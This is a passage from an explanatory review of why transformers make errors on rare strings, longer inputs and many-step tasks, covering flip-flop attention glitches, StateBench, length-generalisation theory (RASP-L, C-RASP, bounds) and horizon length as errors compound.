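| Fixed instead of learned position encodings | Fewer on dense strings | No |
| LSTM instead of a transformer | No errors found | In 100 of 100 runs |

Training on the rare strings worked best, but 19 of the 25 runs still made some errors. This approach also changes the problem, because those strings are then no longer rare, and it requires the developer to know in advance which inputs will be rare.

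Sharpening made many attention heads focus on single positions, as intended, but in some networks they focused on an early write instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues suggest that early positions get too much emphasis in training because more positions can attend to them.

They did not test chain of thought, which would let a model write down the stored bit after each instruction. They accepted earlier evidence that this works on long synthetic strings, but argued that glitches could still occur inside a single reasoning step.

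### Changing the attention mechanism

Since 2023, researchers have come much closer to removing the errors by redesigning attention. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems described above with a method called Threshold Relative Attention. The method first discards every position whose score falls below a threshold, so irrelevant symbols get no weight. It then measures distance by counting only the remaining positions, so the latest write is always the nearest candidate, whether 3 or 300 ignored symbols come after it.

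They compared it with other designs in small four-layer transformers, using four seeds each. The table shows the percentage of strings that each design got entirely right.

| Design | Training distribution | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Rotary encoding (common in current models) | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
| Contextual Position Encoding | 100 | 100 | 95.1 |
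| Threshold Relative Attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four designs score the same on the training distribution, yet the first two have nearly opposite weaknesses. The measure is strict because a dense string contains about 115 reads, so a model with 99% accuracy on each read would get only 31% of strings entirely right. However, four seeds are not many for a problem that varies so much between seeds. If one run in four still produced errors, all four runs would be perfect 32% of the time.

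*PaTH Attention* (2025) instead makes the position encoding depend on the symbols between two positions, so those symbols can change how strongly the two positions match. With a single layer, rotary encoding had an error rate of 40.3% on sparse strings, while PaTH had an error rate of 0.0001%, or one in a million.

Theory also suggests that the task is difficult for standard transformers. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised form of training, transformers will handle longer inputs on any task that a program in C-RASP, a simple counting language, can solve. C-RASP cannot solve the flip-flop task, roughly because knowing how many zeros and ones have been written does not reveal which came last. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out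 exactly which finite-memory tasks C-RASP can solve, and found that this predicted the behaviour of trained transformers better than earlier classifications did. The 2024 proof does not show that transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP, and the evidence that they do comes from experiments.

### The return of recurrent networks

Recurrent layers have also returned, usually in hybrids with attention. One popular kind, Gated DeltaNet, keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it at each token. On the flip-flop task, it can replace a row of the table at a write instruction and leave the table unchanged at an ignore instruction.

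*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests such networks on harder versions of the task. State tracking means keeping up with values that change over the course of a text. In this benchmark, StateBench, a model follows a list of assignments to several variables and gives their final values. There are four classes of problem:

- Each variable keeps its first value.
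- Assignments overwrite old values with new ones, as in a flip-flop.
- Assignments add to a variable's current value.
- Assignments swap the values of two variables, alongside ordinary overwriting.

The networks had 275 million parameters and were trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments. Those with Gated DeltaNet layers handled the first three classes essentially perfectly on lists of up to 64,000 assignments, but their accuracy on the class with swaps fell beyond the training lengths. The transformers learned overwriting at the training lengths but failed on longer lists. Those with no position encoding got worse as soon as lists exceeded the training lengths, and those with rotary encoding got worse at about ten times the training length.

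It is less clear how much this helps a model trained on ordinary text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with a closely matched hybrid that has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. The hybrid did 14.1% better on RULER, a long-context test, at 64,000 tokens. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that the hybrid's advantage disappeared when the next token was a copy of earlier text. This fits the idea that attention is good at finding old text and recurrence is good at tracking what has changed since.

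But when StateBench tested the same two models without special training, both reached only about 90% on overwriting, even in their best text format. On the class with swaps, both were at chance at every length. A recurrent layer gives a network somewhere to store the current value, but training on ordinary text does not guarantee that the network learns to do so.

### Do glitches explain errors in large language models?

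Liu and colleagues suggested that attention glitches cause some of the errors in which large language models contradict their prompts. They said that confirming or refuting this was far outside the scope of their paper, but they did test language models on a flip-flop task in plain English. Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate fruit (a distraction), and the model had to say whether the light was on. Among five models of the time, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the larger ones did better, and all of them got worse as the text got longer. A glitch would produce this pattern, but so would a failure to understand the task from a few examples.

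Stronger evidence would show that a model specifically returns outdated values, and that the error happens when it looks up the value. On the first point, Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on lists that repeatedly gave new values to 46 categories, such as musical instruments. Asked for the latest value in each category, the models averaged 94% accuracy when each category had received 3 values and 3% when each had received 300. Asked for the first value in the same lists, they still averaged 25% at 300 values, so length alone does not explain the drop.

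In a larger group of models, 56% of the wrong answers about the latest values were earlier values from the right category, and only 0.2% were invented. Most of the rest gave no value. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that models first answered wrongly with values from just before the latest one, then with much older ones as updates accumulated.

The failures in Chattaraj and Raj's test were also erratic. With 200 or more values per category, a model tended to score either above 85% or below 5% on a list, although the lists differed only in their random content and the models used greedy decoding. Chattaraj and Raj see this as a sign that attention settles on one candidate and excludes the rest, but they didn't examine the attention. Not every model has this problem. On their overall measure for latest values, which has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored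 170.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of small open models. The prompts set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's value. When Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, a simple classifier trained on its last layer still recovered the correct value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Repeating the correct value closer to the question raised the model's score from 0 to 399 out of 400.

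This supports the idea that models can have the right value available and still output another, but it fits less well with the specific mechanisms that Liu and colleagues proposed. If attention had missed the right value, the last layer would probably not contain it. The failure seems to come later, when values the network has already retrieved compete to become the output. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) describes a similar competition in multi-step reasoning, where some attention heads suppress the correct answer and removing them can restore it. Karim and colleagues limit their claims to synthetic tasks, and nobody has measured what share of ordinary language-model errors have this cause.

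Simple overwriting may no longer be the main difficulty for current models. StateBench also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and all four did well on the first two classes, including the one built from flip-flops. On problems that add to a variable or swap two variables, their accuracy fell to chance once the inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

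## Failure on inputs longer than those in training

Developers of deployed models rarely publish how long their training inputs were, so it is unclear whether StateBench's longest lists were longer than anything the failing models saw in training. Researchers who train small networks choose the training lengths themselves, so they can test directly for length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any in the training data.

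Accuracy at the trained lengths is not enough to determine whether a model also works on longer inputs. Errors on a rare type of input lower the average a little if the test includes that type, but if the test stops at the longest training length, errors on longer inputs have no effect on the average.

A network trained to add numbers of up to 15 digits could learn to add correctly, or it could learn to add only the last 15 columns and ignore everything to their left. Both rules give the same answer to all $10^{30}$ sums of such numbers, so testing every one would not show which rule the network had learned. For 20-digit numbers, the second rule is always wrong. Both rules have zero loss on the short sums, so the training data do not favour either one. Which rule the network learns depends on its design, the notation for the numbers and chance.

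### From 15 digits to 100

In early experiments, models mostly failed on inputs longer than those in training. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained versions of T5, a pretrained language model from Google, to add numbers. They wrote each digit's place value next to it, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". With this notation, models trained on numbers of up to 60 digits got at least 99.8% of sums right on tests with the same maximum length. But models trained on numbers of up to 15 digits got no 20-digit sums right, even with 3 billion parameters.

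Training on longer sums helped. After training on up to 50 digits, the 3-billion-parameter model got 98.8% of 60-digit sums right. Larger models did not always do better, since a model with 220 million parameters got 86.2% and one with 770 million got only 44.2%. Adding more training sums of the same length stopped helping beyond a certain point. A model trained on up to 30 digits scored between 20% and 50% at 60 digits, whether it had 100,000 training sums or 10 million.

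The wrong answers could look complete. In one 60-digit sum, a model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits wrote the place values in order from 10e60 to 10e38, skipped the next ten, and continued in order from 10e27 to the end. Nogueira and colleagues saw this skipping across model sizes and training sets, but could not explain it.

Anil and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, found that pretrained models fine-tuned on reasoning tasks also generalised poorly to longer problems. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) reported the first large success on addition in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters from scratch on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums entirely right.

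### The recipe for 100-digit sums

Adding the digits in a column involves only 200 cases (10 × 10 digit pairs, with or without a carry), and these are the same at every length. Finding the right column is harder, because a longer sum puts the digits at new positions and new distances from each other.

The first change was to reverse the digits so the units come first. Each digit of the answer then depends only on its own column and the carry from the column before it.

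The second was to label the columns with index hints. With both changes, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8, where "a" marks the units and "b" the tens. After writing "b" in the answer, the network can find the earlier b's and use the digits next to them, without counting columns. When the researchers removed the hints, every type of position encoding they tried failed on longer sums.

The third was to randomise positions. A transformer receives information about each token's position, and short training inputs don't include high position numbers. During training, the researchers therefore gave the tokens random position numbers, in increasing order, from a range larger than the length of any test input.

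The last part was a position encoding called FIRE, which adds a learned term to the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$:

$$b(i,j) = f\!\left(\frac{\psi(i-j)}{\psi(\max\{L,i\})}\right), \qquad \psi(x) = \log(cx+1).$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network, and $c$ and $L$ are learned numbers. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 however long the input is, so $f$ never receives a value outside that range. With the other encodings, accuracy visibly declined beyond 60 digits.

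The recipe still limits how long a sum can be. The researchers labelled columns with an ordered set of 102 hint symbols and started each training sum at a random point in the set, so that short sums gave practice with all the symbols. A sum with more than 102 columns would not have enough symbols to label them all.

The 100-digit test also used random numbers, in which long carries are rare. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) had introduced index hints a year earlier and tested them on sums with the longest possible carry chains. With reversed answers, most runs trained on more than 40 digits got all of these sums right at 50 digits. With answers in the usual order, none of the runs generalised to longer sums of this kind, although networks trained on either format generalised to longer random sums. A test on random sums would therefore not have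 shown the difference. When the researchers trained on sums with an even spread of carry lengths, the usual order worked too.

### Ten runs with the same training loss

The words "not robustly" in the title of the 2024 paper refer to differences between training runs. All ten runs used the same recipe and order of training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. Every run reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy at the trained lengths, yet accuracy on longer sums varied widely. At 100 digits, two runs got almost nothing right. In another 15 runs, which combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders, both the weights and the order affected accuracy on longer sums, although some starting weights did well with all five orders. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single run.

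A best-of-ten score is weak evidence of how a typical run performs. If each run had only a 20% chance of reaching 98%, the best of ten would reach it 89% of the time.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Such models can behave very differently on other data, and the usual test doesn't show which will do so. The flip-flop networks are one example, since their errors on rare strings changed with the random seed. Nogueira and colleagues had already found in 2021 that changing only the seed used to generate the training sums moved accuracy on longer sums by 20 to 40 percentage points.

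The errors at 100 digits fell in an easily described group, long sums, but followed no clear pattern within it. Excluding the two failed runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, the wrong digits were spread fairly evenly over the columns, and carries made no significant difference. Zhou, Alon and colleagues suggest that attention glitches may be the cause, but they did not test this.

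Using a larger network did not make the runs more consistent. A network with 268 million parameters also did worse at 100 digits than one with 5 million, which reached 80%. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the variation between runs only slightly.

A developer can find the best run only by testing every run on long inputs. This is easy for addition, because a program can generate 100-digit sums, but the developer could also train on those sums, which would remove the problem. Length generalisation matters most when long examples are hard to obtain or nobody can check the answers, and choosing the best run is also hard in those cases.

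### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Transformers extend to longer inputs much more easily on some tasks than on others. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings. When no symbol appeared twice, transformers trained on strings of up to 40 symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly. They failed on strings longer than those in training when the strings used only two distinct symbols, such as a b a a b.

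In the first task, the network can search the original string for the symbol it has just written, then write the one that follows it. This works at any length. But if the string is full of a's, finding an "a" does not show which one to continue from, so the network needs exact positions.

To make this kind of reasoning precise, the researchers used RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. A RASP program can apply a function to each token, or pick out earlier tokens that meet a condition and average their values. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. RASP-L is a restricted version in which a program can compare two positions or move one step forward or back, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. The researchers excluded other arithmetic because if a network learned to halve positions up to 20,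 nothing in its training would make it halve 50 correctly.

Their RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably extend to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

- One fixed transformer can give the right next token at every length.
- A short RASP-L program can do the same.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

The last condition rules out shortcuts like the 15-column rule if the shortcut's program is shorter than the correct one. It also explains why networks trained to count from one number to another did not generalise at all when every training example had the same length.

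The conjecture matched the results on seven tasks. Networks generalised to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying strings without repeated symbols, but not on parity, ordinary addition or copying strings with repeated symbols. The conjecture also predicted which format changes would help, and this is stronger evidence for it than matching known results.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not claim that networks learn the RASP-L program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that they do. A large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists.

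### C-RASP and the guarantee in the limit

Nobody had defined RASP-L precisely enough to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. C-RASP, the counting language in which no program can solve the flip-flop task, is precise enough for such proofs. A C-RASP program can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no answers. In an extended version, programs can also refer to nearby positions and repeating patterns of positions.

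This five-line program, from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, decides whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab". The columns on the right show its values for the string b a a b.

| Line | What it computes at each position | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of a's exactly one position back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |
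| 3 | Is this symbol b, and is line 2 "yes"? | no | no | no | yes |
| 4 | Number of times line 3 has been "yes" so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

The answer is the last entry in the last line. The same five lines work for a string of any length.

No such program exists for parity. C-RASP can count the ones in a string but has no operation for testing whether a count is even, and the paper proves that no combination of C-RASP's other operations can do this at every length. Copying arbitrary strings is also impossible, because a program in effect passes only a fixed number of counts from the first half of the input to the second. A count up to $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ bits to store, while a random string of $N$ bits takes $N$, so the counts cannot hold all the information in a long string.

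The guarantee applies to an idealised form of training that selects, for each length $n$, a transformer that is right on every input of length up to $n/2$ and is close to the simplest one possible. Simplicity is measured by a penalty on the transformer's layers, attention heads, numerical precision, weights and attention between distant positions. If the task has a program in the extended C-RASP, then for all $n$ above some $N_0$, every transformer selected this way is right on all inputs of length up to $n$.

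The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one gives a wrong answer at some finite input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all of these errors, only correct algorithms remain.

Experiments agreed well with the theory. The researchers took 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols handled strings of 101 to 150 symbols on the 13 tasks and failed on the other four. However, the researchers had tuned the training settings using strings of up to 100 symbols, so the networks had some indirect help with longer inputs. The guarantee also gives no value for $N_0$, which a developer would need.

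### How long the training inputs must be

Suppose two transformers agree on all inputs up to length $N$. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first bounds on how large $N$ must be to guarantee that they also approximately agree on all longer inputs.

Their proof replaces long inputs with short ones. Suppose that a network's output depends only on the share of each symbol in the input. A string of a million symbols with 30% a's then gives the same output as a string of ten symbols with three a's. If two such networks agree on every short string, they must also agree on the long strings that the short ones stand in for. For one-layer networks with limited numerical precision, it is enough for $N$ to be of the order of the larger of two terms:

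$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta^7\left(\frac{\tau\,L\,|\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between the highest attention score and the next, $L$ a measure of the size of the weights, $\Delta$ the period of the position encoding, $|\Sigma|$ the number of different symbols, $\tau$ the distance over which relative position matters, and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second term by 64. Because these are upper limits, much shorter inputs may be enough in practice. In experiments with small networks, the error levelled off as test inputs got longer, and did so at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

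Izzo and colleagues also proved a bound for a restricted kind of two-layer network. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) showed that no such bound exists for C-RASP in general, even for programs of depth two. A depth-one program counts symbols, and a depth-two program also counts the positions where a count of symbols meets some condition.

They assume an idealised learner with perfect data. It receives an upper limit $c$ on the size of the target program and the right answer for every string up to some length. It can then go through all programs of that size and discard those that give a wrong answer. The length it needs is

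$$f(c) = \max_{P,\,P'}\; \min\{|w| : P(w) \ne P'(w)\},$$

where $P$ and $P'$ range over all pairs of programs of size up to $c$ that differ on at least one string. In other words, $f(c)$ is the length at which the hardest pair to tell apart first gives different answers.

The proof shows that a formula for an upper limit on $f(c)$ could be used to solve a problem that no computer can solve. Let $P'$ be a program that rejects every string. To find out whether another program $P$ ever accepts a string, one could calculate the limit and run $P$ on every string up to that length. If $P$ rejected them all, it would reject every longer string too, just as $P'$ does.

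C-RASP programs can check solutions to equations. A string can represent $x = 2$ by containing two x's. To represent $2 \times 3 = 6$, it can contain two x's, three y's and three blocks of two z's, with extra marker symbols that let the program check the size of each block by comparing counts. For any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, there is a depth-two program that accepts only strings representing whole-number solutions. Deciding whether the program accepts any string therefore means deciding whether the equation has such a solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can solve it in general.

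The required length is finite for any given program size. But it grows with program size faster than any function a computer can calculate, so there is no general way to work out when the training inputs are long enough.

The result is different for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention. These can count only up to a limit, so they can solve fewer tasks, but a length exponential in the size of the network is always enough and sometimes necessary. For example, a one-layer network with $p$-bit precision can check whether a string has at least $2^p$ a's. With $p = 16$, the threshold is 65,536. The right answer for every shorter string is "no", so the data from those strings are the same as for a task where the answer is always "no".

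Real computers use fixed precision, so this second result is closer to practice. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that ordinary training, with less data and no exhaustive search, can only be harder than their idealised setting. This is true if the goal is a guarantee that covers every program of a given size. But a learner that picks the shortest program that fits the data might find the right one long before the data have ruled out all the others. The theorem allows this, but it means that no general procedure can confirm that the learner has seen enough data.

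### A few long strings or many short ones

The bounds discussed so far assume that training includes every string up to some length. Real training sets contain only a sample of those strings, so a developer has to choose between more examples and longer ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied this choice for fixed-precision transformers.

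One task was to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. Only about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 contain all the letters, so the answer for almost every training example is "no". At length 60, 78% of random strings contain them all, about 260,000 times the proportion at length 15.

Their general bound has the same form. With $N$ random training strings of length up to $K$ over an alphabet of $s$ symbols, the error rate on strings of any greater length is, with high probability, at most

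$$\frac{\rho B}{N\,a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C].$$

$B$ grows with the size of the networks, $\rho$ is $s/(s-1)$, and $C$ is a threshold length that depends on the task and the network. The last term is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries, each with probability $1/s$. If $K$ is below $C$, this probability is zero and no number of strings gives a guarantee. With two symbols and $C = 20$, it is about one in a million at $K = 20$ and 56% at $K = 40$, so doubling the length divides the number of strings needed by about 590,000. Beyond $K = 40$, making the strings longer brings little benefit compared with adding more of them.

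In experiments with ordinary training, longer strings also greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The researchers kept only runs with perfect training accuracy and tested them on strings five times as long. They note that their bounds contain very large constants, so the formula shows the trade-off between the length and number of examples but does not give usable numbers for a real model. It also leaves out position encodings, which made a large difference on addition tasks.

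The addition experiments of 2024 fit this picture. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used fewer training sums when the sums were longer:

| Longest training sums | Number of training sums | Length reached |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits |

Because the lengths were uniformly distributed, all four sets contained a similar total number of digits, about 615 to 660 million for each of the two numbers added. The set with the fewest and longest sums gave by far the best results.

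### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought can turn one long computation into many short steps, which may be the same whatever the length of the input. In experiments by Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, networks did no better than chance at parity on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. When the networks wrote down the running parity at each 1, along with an index hint, most runs trained on more than 35 bits were perfect at 50 bits. But the format mattered, and when the task was to find the most common symbol, a chain of thought that looked natural to people made the results worse.

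Theorists had proved that a transformer with a chain of thought can, given the right weights, carry out any computation. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that this result does not carry over to length generalisation. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, C-RASP guarantees length generalisation only for problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps is probably outside this class.

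The two obstacles are copying text with repeats and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues solve the first by giving every position its own label, which they call a signpost. Signposts generalise index hints, and longer inputs need more of them. They solve the second by recording changes instead of values. If a bit starts at 0, its current value is the number of changes from 0 to 1 minus the number of changes from 1 to 0. A program that can only count can therefore find the latest value, which it could not do in the original flip-flop task. With both methods, the guarantee extends to anything a computer can calculate.

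Researchers trained networks on inputs of length up to 30 and tested them on lengths up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed on longer inputs, while one that fitted C-RASP worked up to 60. On a task with permutations of five objects, adding signposts extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved the results further. The researchers reported only the three best seeds, which they chose using a validation set that included longer inputs, so the results show what these formats make possible but not how often a training run succeeds.

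Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, dropped the idealised learner and proved what gradient descent, the standard training method, does in a one-layer transformer. They compared two kinds of task in which a series of actions changes a state. In the first, only one action leads from any given state to any other, as in turning a dial with six positions. In the second, many actions can produce the same change, just as 24 of the 120 permutations of five objects move the first object to second place.

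Networks trained on short problems of the first kind could also solve much longer ones, but on the second kind they succeeded only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. The difference comes from attention, which learns to focus sharply on the relevant step in the first kind but remains partly spread over distracting steps in the second. A network can provably extend its range on the second kind by training on its own solutions, doubling the problem length each time.

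Another approach is to apply the same layers more times for longer inputs. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), networks that did this generalized to longer inputs than the baselines did on tasks such as parity and addition.

### Long inputs to a model in use

The negative results concern guarantees that cover a whole class of programs at every length. None of these theorems shows that a particular model fails at a particular length. A developer who needs a model to do one task on inputs of up to 500 digits can train and test it at that length, and the theorems do not rule out success.

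A good score on short inputs does not show that a model will handle longer ones, and neither does a large context window (the maximum amount of text a model accepts). A model may accept a million tokens even if its training included no example of a given task longer than a page.

The differences between seeds also matter when a developer retrains a model. A new version can match the old one on every test with short inputs and still fail on long inputs that the old version handled. The developer therefore needs to repeat the tests with long inputs for each version.

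It is less certain how well the theory applies to large language models, because their training mixes many tasks and formats. Kraus and colleagues tried their two techniques on three open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Adding numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy on logical formulas and permutations, especially on longer problems. In a separate test, the models read a list of variable assignments in code and gave the final values without writing out any steps. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each variable's old and new value. The tests of signposts used 100 problems at each length, enough to reveal large improvements, but a model with an error rate of 3% could still answer all 100 correctly.

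## Errors that build up over many steps

A longer input usually takes more steps to process, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. Accuracy can therefore fall with length even when a model has trained on inputs of that length and learned the right procedure. High accuracy on single steps can hide this decline.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. To find the number of steps $H_s$ at which the success rate has fallen to $s$, set $p^{H_s} = s$ and take logarithms:

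$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model's horizon length is the number of steps it can complete without error at a stated success rate. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps at a 50% success rate, but only one step at a 99% success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
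| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Of the models in the last two rows, the more accurate one can therefore handle tasks ten times as long, but the two would be hard to tell apart on a test of 1,000 single steps. The less accurate model would make about one error and the other probably none.

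The ratios between the columns are the same in every row because $\ln p$ cancels. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 = 0.32$ times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

The formula's result depends on both of its assumptions. For example, if a model with a 1% error rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, it behaves like a model with a 0.1% error rate, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

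Errors may also be more common on some tasks than on others. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and has 98% step accuracy on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 50% of 500-step tasks, whereas the formula predicts 0.7%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) relaxes the first assumption for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. It replaces the single number $p$ with a Markov chain, in which the chances of finishing, failing or moving on depend on what the agent is doing, such as planning or reading a tool's output. In simulated runs, the predicted success rates were within about five percentage points of the actual rates at every number of steps.

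### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how far language models depart from the formula. They gave the models the plan and all the necessary facts in order to test execution (carrying out a plan) separately from planning (choosing the steps).

The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and give the new total. If the first two words are "house" (12) and "river" (−30), the correct totals are 12 and −18.

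The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best one, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, the share would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Falling to 50% by turn 15 requires an average step accuracy of about 95.5%, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn.

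The researchers confirmed the drop by scoring each update separately, so that a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as right. They considered two explanations: the conversation was getting longer, and the model's own mistakes were accumulating in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and chose how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further when they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because language models learn to produce likely continuations, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

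Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns were correct, but planting errors in those turns still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make further mistakes after its first one, but it cannot explain the short horizons. Horizon length counts only runs without a mistake, where the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate.

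Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh.

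Some evidence supports the second reason, because showing ordinary models only the last few turns also helped. This works for a running sum, which needs only the latest total, but it would fail on a task that needs older information. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text, while the Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic errors during the check.

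Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. The researchers reviewed annotated agent failures on three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough, since an agent can also repeat a mistake because it does not know the right action.

In another test, the models received many words at once and had to give the final total. A model's score was the largest number of words at which it was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models scored six or lower. The table shows results for thinking models, with the step accuracy that the formula implies.

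| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 handled sums 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, with an implied step accuracy less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

In theory, a transformer can add many numbers in parallel, so a model could learn to do this task without going through the steps. A second experiment therefore used multiplication of two-by-two matrices, which probably has no such shortcut. Without written reasoning, the models could not multiply even two matrices. As before, thinking helped a great deal.

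These models all date from 2025, but StateBench showed that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol still fail to keep accurate running totals over many steps.

### The dispute over puzzles

Sinha and colleagues were partly responding to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three involved crossing a river, jumping checkers and rearranging blocks.

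The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. The Apple researchers concluded that the models' ability to reason breaks down on sufficiently complex problems.

Opus and Lawsen (2025) raised one objection, about output limits, in a short reply whose first listed author is the AI model Claude Opus. A puzzle with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and each move takes about 12 tokens to write. A solution for 13 disks therefore needs about 98,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. The objection is right about the largest puzzles, but it does not explain the collapse, because accuracy was already near zero at 10 disks, where the list of moves needs only about 12,000 tokens.

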